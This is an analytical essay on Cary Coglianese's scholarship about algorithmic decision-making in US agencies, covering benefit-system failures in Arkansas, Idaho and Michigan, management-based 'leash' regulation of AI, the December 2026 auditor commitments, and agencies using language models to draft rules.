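In the Daedalus essay *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese argued that automation could not only satisfy administrative law but also serve two of its main aims, expert decisions and democratic accountability, better than the status quo does. On expertise, he cited the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had adopted an algorithm to predict which veterans were at high risk of suicide. One of the department's psychiatrists said that trained experts were "no good at it". On accountability, he built on the 2017 point that an algorithm has no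 interests of its own. Thousands of officials can drift from what Congress wanted, and automation would leave less room for that. Coglianese acknowledged that this holds only if the designers answer to the public and choose the right objective.

His main reservation was that people who deal with government about something serious want someone to listen to them, and Mathews balancing gives almost no weight to that. Some scholars favour a right to a human decision. Coglianese thought this would keep all the flaws of human decisions to save one virtue, and he proposed a right to human empathy instead. Courts could require agencies to offer personal help to people facing automated decisions that affect important interests. He hoped automation would free staff for this work, since by one estimate federal employees spend only 2% of their time communicating with people outside their agencies.

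The proposal separates listening from deciding, which is a problem if the listener can't change anything. A claimant who tells a sympathetic official that the system has misread her medical file wants the official to correct the mistake. The proposal also conflicts with saving money, because much of the saving from automation comes from employing fewer people, and an agency that cuts those staff won't have them available to listen.

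Many critics want a negative right, to be free from algorithmic decisions. In *From Negative to Positive Algorithm Rights* (2022), Coglianese and Kat Hefter suggested that people might one day claim a positive right to have the government use an algorithm. They compared AI to DNA analysis, breathalysers and radar speed detectors, which all met suspicion when they were new but which people later came to expect or demand. If a tested system made far fewer mistakes about disability than judges do, for instance, a claimant might object to a judge deciding without it.

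The case for a right to an algorithmic decision follows from comparing algorithms with human officials. If accuracy is a reason to allow an algorithm, a large enough gain in accuracy is a reason to require one. The analogy with DNA testing is weaker for predictions, though. A DNA test helps to establish what happened in one case, and the defence can have another laboratory repeat it. A forecast that a claimant will be unable to work is based on what happened to other people, and there is nothing comparable to retest. Coglianese and Hefter treated the right as something that might come later, after standards and audits had matured.

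### The case against automated agencies

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron had described how automation was affecting benefit claimants. Colorado's benefits system contained more than 900 rules that had never gone through public notice and comment, and programmers had got some of them wrong. The state ended the Medicaid coverage of breast cancer patients under income and asset limits that no law authorised, and refused food stamps to people with drug convictions, contrary to state law. Citron argued that a programmer who mistranslates a rule has in effect made a new one, without the authority to make rules or the procedure for making them.

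She also criticised Mathews balancing, which rests on the assumption that an extra safeguard is cheap in one case and expensive across thousands. But a thorough check of software costs a lot once and then protects everyone the system handles, so a court that looks only at one claimant's case will undervalue the check.

Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, made a more basic objection. Courts let Congress hand power to agencies because agencies have expertise, respond flexibly and can use discretion in individual cases. If officials pass their decisions to a system they can't explain or adjust, they give up the qualities that justified the delegation, and Congress might as well hire the software company itself. Calo and Citron argued that Coglianese and Lehr had confused the nondelegation test with the reasons behind it. An objective function might satisfy the words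 "intelligible principle" even though the agency no longer had any expertise to contribute.

They supported this with evidence from litigation. In Arkansas, nurses used to visit disabled Medicaid recipients, go through a 286-question survey and set their weekly hours of home care. In 2016 the state let an algorithm set the hours. About 47% of recipients were worse off, and those who sued had lost an average of 43% of their care. The system recorded an amputee as having no foot problems. When the algorithm's author checked one plaintiff's case by hand during the trial, he found a mistake that the agency had missed. A federal judge barred the state from automating these decisions until it could explain them.

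Idaho built its own tool to set care budgets. More than 18% of the records it was based on were incomplete or not believable, and the agency knew that up to 15% of recipients would get too little money. When the American Civil Liberties Union asked why its clients' care had fallen, the agency called the method a trade secret.

The Michigan case affected the most people. In 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced a $45 million system called MiDAS, which it expected to replace 400 employees, a third of its staff. One of its checks averaged a person's earnings over a quarter. Suppose a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other eight weeks. The formula would assign her $500 of income for each week, so her report would look like fraud. Over two years the agency accused at least 34,000 people of fraud,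 demanded penalties of 400% and took money from wages and tax refunds. It later reversed 64% of the findings, and other estimates put the share of false accusations above 90%.

### What the comparison can answer

Coglianese has a good reply to much of this. He noted in the ACUS report that the lawsuits up to then concerned algorithms that do not learn, and Michigan's averaging formula is plainly one. The failures are therefore weak evidence about how accurate machine learning would be. Both states also fell short of his own standards, since Idaho did not have adequate data and Michigan did not check its system's findings. If Michigan had run MiDAS alongside its staff for a few months, the fivefold rise in fraud findings would have been an obvious warning.

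But the reply assumes that agencies are well managed, and these agencies were automating to save money. Calo and Citron blame years of underfunding for many decisions to automate. An agency short of money is the least likely to pay for pilots, audits and data scientists. Coglianese rightly objects when critics compare real algorithms with ideal officials, but it is also a mistake to compare real officials with algorithms that only an ideal agency would run. A fair test would use the systems that agencies actually buy and maintain, and by that test Michigan's staff probably did better than MiDAS.

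These systems did not learn from data, but that is only partly reassuring. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued Arkansas, found many of the errors by comparing the code and its handbook with the cases of more than 150 people. He could do that because the rules were written down. With a learned model, he could have tested outputs but would have had no written rule for each factor to check. Coglianese and Lai are right that one algorithm is easier to correct than thousands of employees, but it can also repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone notices.

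Calo and Citron's evidence also has limits, which they acknowledge. Lawsuits probably bring out the worst systems, most of their examples come from states rather than federal agencies, and the courts did step in. Calo and Citron favour tools that add to an agency's expertise, and they don't want to ban the technology. The promising examples they cite include the same water inspection study that Coglianese and Lai use.

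Comparing error rates partly answers the objection about legitimacy. If expertise means getting facts right, a more accurate algorithm makes an agency more expert, and officials do not need to follow every calculation. They do need to know when the system is failing and be able to change it. Arkansas officials admitted that they did not know how their system worked. An agency with capable staff could meet this part of the objection even if it used machine learning.

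Other parts of the objection do not depend on accuracy. Bell argues that people are entitled to individual judgment under announced criteria. An algorithm can show that people with certain attributes usually warrant a certain treatment, but not that this particular person does. Blass, in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, adds that comparing outcomes leaves out how automation changes the way people take part in a legal process. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, think the argument from human failings is far too optimistic for decisions about people. Coglianese could answer that human officials also generalise from types, and often do it worse. That is true, but people can usually ask an official to look again at a fact she overlooked.

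An error rate also requires a right answer to measure against. Whether a miner has black lung disease is a question of fact, so one can count mistakes. How many hours of help a disabled person should get is partly a decision about what the state owes her and how much it will spend. Calo and Citron say that an agency that wants to cut care should announce the cut openly. Coglianese's requirement of a clear goal supports a similar conclusion, because Arkansas would have had to decide how much care people should receive before it could measure whether the nurses or the algorithm made fewer mistakes.

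## 2023 to 2026: regulating AI, and language models inside agencies

By 2023 Coglianese was also writing about how government should regulate the AI that firms build and sell. Coglianese (2023) argued in *Regulating Machine Learning* that the variety among AI algorithms matters more to a regulator than the public's main worries, which were that algorithms act on their own and that nobody can fully explain them. A rule has to generalise, so it works best when the things it covers are alike and cause harm in ways the regulator understands. But AI systems have very different uses. Hospitals use them to find tumours, airlines to fly aircraft and shops to recommend products. Meta has used the same kind of image classifier both to flag harmful posts and to pick posts that people might enjoy. Firms also keep updating their models, and some models change by themselves as they process new data.

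Coglianese concluded that no single agency could regulate AI on its own, although Congressman Ted Lieu had called for one. An agency that oversees trading algorithms has to understand financial markets, and one that oversees self-driving cars has to understand road safety. The federal car-safety regulator had already ordered manufacturers to report crashes involving automated driving, and had pressed Tesla into recalling more than 350,000 vehicles. Coglianese accepted that some problems, such as the effects of social media feeds, had fallen outside existing agencies' responsibilities and might need new agencies. General-purpose models are harder to oversee this way because the same language model can give medical advice and write trading software. Several agencies may oversee its uses without any of them being responsible for the model itself.

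### Rules about means and rules about ends

Coglianese sorts the options for regulating AI using a classification from a 2018 National Academies report. The classification separates rules about means (what a firm does) from rules about ends (what results it gets), and narrow rules from broad ones.

| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Prescriptive rule: no racial variables in a hiring model | Management-based regulation: analyse the risks, plan against them and monitor the results |
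| Ends | Performance standard: a car must stop within a set distance | Liability: pay for the harm a product causes |

A prescriptive rule works if the regulator knows how firms should build the product, but Coglianese thought regulators would almost never know this about AI. A performance standard leaves the method to the firm, but someone has to measure the result. Standards bodies have called for algorithms that are "fair" and "explainable" without saying how to test for either quality. Liability also leaves the method to the firm. Coglianese and Colton Crum, then a doctoral candidate in computer science at Notre Dame, considered performance standards and liability for general-purpose models in *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025). They thought neither was a strong candidate, because monitoring and enforcement would be so difficult.

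Two decades earlier, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) had worked out when management-based regulation makes sense, in *Management-Based Regulation*. It depends on how alike an industry's firms are and how easily government can measure the harm they do. If the firms are alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can prescribe equipment. If the harm is easy to measure, the regulator can set a limit and let each firm find the cheapest way to meet it. If neither is true, requiring firms to plan makes sense because it gets them to use what they know about their own processes, which is more than any inspector knows.

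AI as a whole fits the last case well. The most powerful general-purpose models fit it less well, because only a few companies build them, using similar methods. But those methods change quickly, which Coglianese and Lazer also count as heterogeneity. They thought it too expensive for a regulator to approve every firm's plan in advance where there are many sites, but a regulator could afford to do this for a handful of AI developers.

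### Leashes instead of guardrails

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum set out the full proposal. They compare the regulation they favor to a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects other people only while someone holds the other end. A guardrail marks a fixed path and works with nobody present. They think it is a poor model for AI, which takes too many paths for a regulator to fence and is useful partly because it finds new ones.

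They give a ban on racial variables as an example of a guardrail that fails. Suppose a lender trains a model on its past decisions, and its staff used to refuse most applicants from a district where nearly everyone is Black. Even without data on race, the model can learn to refuse applicants with that postcode. The ban may also make the discrimination harder to find, since a developer who can't use data on race can't compare refusal rates between groups. A narrower ban that kept race out of the model but let testers use it would allow that comparison, but the model could still learn to discriminate by postcode.

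Under management-based regulation, the lender itself would have to keep looking for such problems. Its duties would follow a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. The table lists Coglianese and Crum's suggestions in the order a firm would meet them.

| Stage | What the firm might have to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Record the tool's uses and goals, and list the ways it could fail or cause harm | A social media firm asks whether its feed could worsen users' mental health |
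| Training | Check the data, choose a suitable objective function and consider building in expert knowledge | Radiologists' eye movements steer a model towards the lungs and away from the timestamp on an x-ray |
| Testing | Attack the system on purpose ("red-teaming") and let outsiders review the plan | A reviewer asks a self-driving car company for more tests at night |
| Use | Collect reports of harm, correct the system and retrain staff | Users get a channel for reporting dangerous content |

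The regulator would leave the answers to the firm. A firm would have to consider expert-guided training, for instance, and explain its choice, but could decide against it because collecting the experts' data is expensive and does not always help. Firms would have heavier duties for more dangerous tools. Coglianese and Crum first ask whether a human doing the same task would need regulation. If not, they ask what the worst outcome is that the AI could cause. For a film recommender, it may be that customers cancel their subscriptions.

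Human oversight has to continue because models, uses and risks change after the first review. The night-testing example comes from a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving car killed a woman crossing the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but couldn't tell whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. The human driver meant to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone. The crash supports the case for outside review, but it also shows how little protection a human supervisor may provide. A report for ACUS (2024) on AI in regulatory enforcement similarly calls putting a "human in the loop" unsatisfactory. Oversight under Coglianese and Crum's proposal would need to check whether human supervisors are paying attention.

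Several laws and standards already have such elements. The EU's AI Act calls for a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk systems that covers foreseeable misuse and risks that appear after a product goes on sale. Canada requires its federal agencies to assess the impact of algorithms that replace human decision-makers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a similar voluntary framework. In *Taking Training Seriously*, Coglianese and Crum (2024) found the same approach in standards from the International Organization for Standardization. The EU Act also contains guardrails, such as a ban on social scoring by governments.

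Coglianese and Crum accept fixed rules where the task is narrow or the right response is obvious. An AI-assisted braking system should pass the same test as any other brakes. A regulation might require a chatbot to give crisis line details to anyone who asks how to harm himself. They would still require a management system for the chatbot, because a list of specified dangers will not cover new ones.

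### Evidence from food, chemicals and pollution

The proposal's main empirical support comes from Coglianese and Lazer's study of three American programmes in other industries. Food processors had to find the points in production where contamination could occur, set a limit for each and record whether they kept to it. Plants handling dangerous chemicals had to analyse what could go wrong and write procedures to prevent it, under rules that followed the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. Massachusetts made large users of toxic chemicals write plans to use less, but did not make them carry out the plans.

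| Programme | What happened | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Meat and poultry (1996 rule) | Salmonella was 10% to 60% less common, depending on the product | The same regime also set Salmonella limits |
| Chemical accidents (rules of 1992 and 1996) | Damage claims in the industry fell by 40% from 1987 to 1997 | Half of the period came before the first rule |
| Massachusetts toxic chemicals | Chemical use fell by 41% from 1990 to 1999, and the state's toxic emissions fell by 87% | Many New England states without such a programme also beat the national average on emissions |

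These are before-and-after figures with no control group, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledged. Compliance was also poor. When the Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth, 44 had significant violations, and in 42 of those the firm had not completed its hazard analysis. Salmonella still fell, perhaps because even an incomplete plan does some good, or perhaps because the Salmonella limits caused much of the decline. If the limits were responsible, the meat programme is better evidence for combining leashes with guardrails than for using leashes alone.

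Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, used a stronger design. Fourteen states had adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, so she could follow just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compare those under such laws with the rest. Plants under the laws cut the total weight of their toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. This is the best evidence that a duty to plan can change what firms do. Its main weakness is that plants report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another paper on these programmes, points out that reported releases may rise or fall depending on whether regulators can verify them.

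The results may not carry over to AI. Researchers could evaluate these programmes because laboratories can count bacteria and industrial plants can weigh chemicals. Coglianese recommends management-based regulation for AI largely because nobody has an equally good measure of the harm AI causes. Without such a measure, it would also be hard to tell whether the regulation was working. Regulators could measure harm better by requiring firms to report incidents in a standard form, which Coglianese and Crum suggest for other reasons.

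### Paper compliance, large firms and firm limits

The most common worry is that firms will produce the documents and change nothing. Coglianese warned that impact assessments could become "rote paperwork exercises", and that the evidence for long-term benefits was less clear. His early work with Lazer identified a deeper problem, which is that a firm's expertise is most valuable for finding hazards an inspector would miss, but those are also the hazards the firm can most safely leave out of its plan. Coglianese and Crum reply that regulators or other outsiders must audit the firms and have access to information about how the firms trained and ran their systems.

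That reply is right, but it depends on auditors who can judge a plan. At the meat plants, government inspectors were always present and could see whether staff followed the plan, but they lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. An AI regulator with a similar backlog would be reviewing models that firms had long since replaced.

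Another objection is that the duties favour large firms. Suppose a risk management system costs $1 million a year to run. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $1 billion, but 20% for one with sales of $5 million. Coglianese and Crum do not address this directly. Their principle that the leash should match the danger would spare a small firm with a harmless product. It would not spare one with a dangerous product, and probably should not. A small firm that builds on another company's model may also have no access to the training data it is supposed to assess. A sensible rule would put that duty on the company that trained the model.

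Some critics would say that certain dangers call for firm limits regardless of a company's plan. Coglianese and Crum reply that the two approaches are compatible, since a regulator can add fixed rules for well-understood problems. But the case for a fixed limit can also be strong where a problem is poorly understood and a mistake would be irreversible, because checking and correcting works only if the first failure is survivable. Severity alone does not rule out management duties, since the chemical rules already apply them to disaster risks. Coglianese and Crum would also let a regulator require a firm to get its plan approved where a system has a bad record. For the gravest risks, it would be safer to require approval before any record exists.

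They also recognise that an AI tool might not respond to control by its developer or the regulator, as a dog might refuse to obey. Closer monitoring helps only if the people doing it can still see what the system does and stop it. Otherwise, a leash offers little protection, and the question is whether the firm should run the system at all.

### The December 2026 commitments

A partial test of this approach is under way. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31 to monitor model safety. By that date they are also to announce a process for setting up internal controls, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post. The controls are meant to monitor the models' alignment and keep them from accessing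 computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

Safety teams, internal controls and audits are all typical of management-based regulation. But these commitments are voluntary, whereas Coglianese proposes legal duties. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Even the weakest programme in the 2003 study, in Massachusetts, made planning compulsory and required a state-authorised planner to certify each plan.

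Coglianese and Lazer warned that auditors whom firms choose and pay have a reason to be lenient, so government must be able to check the auditors. If the six companies' audits are superficial, that would be only weak evidence against management-based regulation, because Coglianese's proposal includes a regulator who could object. Good audits would show that the work is feasible, but not that companies would keep doing it once political attention moved elsewhere.

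### Federal guidance on agencies' own AI

The federal government has applied similar ideas to itself. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden told agencies to set up AI governance boards. According to The Regulatory Review's *A People-and-Processes Approach to AI Governance*, he also told OMB to develop minimum practices, including public notice, continuous monitoring and human consideration of adverse decisions. In its memorandum, OMB then called on agencies to assess each system's purpose, risks and data, and to test its performance in real conditions at least once a year and after significant changes.

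Coglianese and Crum cite the order and the memorandum as examples of a leash. They add that the order never directly imposed binding requirements on AI firms, and that President Trump has rescinded it. OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept its management-based core of impact assessments, testing and monitoring for high-impact uses. The ACUS report says the earlier memorandum made agencies' use of AI more transparent, but warns that accountability also requires that the public can influence policy.

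### When a language model drafts the rule

Rulemaking already gives the public that opportunity through notice and comment, but language models may change what people are commenting on. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation plans to use Gemini, Google's language model, to draft rules. In the 2017 article, an algorithm only chose among rules that officials had written. With Gemini, officials describe what they want in ordinary language, and the model can write both the rule and the reasons for it. We can therefore only infer how far the 2017 argument applies.

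The nondelegation argument still holds in a simpler form. An official who reads, revises and signs a draft has made the decision, whether the draft came from Gemini or a junior lawyer. But the agency can no longer point to a precise objective function to prove that it controls the goal. Google chose the objectives used in training, and none of them measures how well a rule carries out a transport statute. The comparison with a thermometer also fails, because a thermometer only measures temperature, while a language model can draft the limit itself.

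Coglianese's point that an algorithm has no interests of its own also needs qualifying. Google's parent company owns Waymo, whose self-driving cars the department regulates. The department ought to check whether Gemini's output favours Waymo before using it on a rule about self-driving cars, though the ownership alone is not evidence that it does.

The hardest problem is the requirement that agencies give reasons for their rules. In 2017 the worry was that an algorithm would give an accurate answer without explaining it. But a language model writes a fluent explanation that may have nothing to do with why officials chose the rule. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it was contrived. An agency that picks a rule first and then asks Gemini to justify it risks having its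 reason rejected too.

The explanation may also be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose a draft rule on lorry brakes says that shorter stopping distances would save 200 lives a year and cites a real study that covered only cars. An official would have to read the study, not just check that it exists, to catch the error. Courts defer to agencies' technical judgments on the assumption that officials made those judgments. If the record shows that nobody checked the model's analysis, a judge has much less reason to defer. Since the end of Chevron deference, the agency can't count on deference to its reading of the statute either.

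Coglianese and Crum did not discuss rule drafting, but their approach suggests that the department should write down which tasks Gemini may perform, test it on past rulemakings whose mistakes are known, keep the prompts and drafts, and name an official to check each factual claim against its source. The department could set fixed tests for narrow tasks, much as Coglianese and Crum would for a car's brakes. For example, it could compare the mistakes Gemini and its own staff make when checking whether citations support the text. No test can settle the right balance between safety and cost, so the department would depend on the judgment of officials who had read the evidence. If the department adopts Gemini mainly to write rules faster, staff will be most tempted to skip that reading because it takes time.
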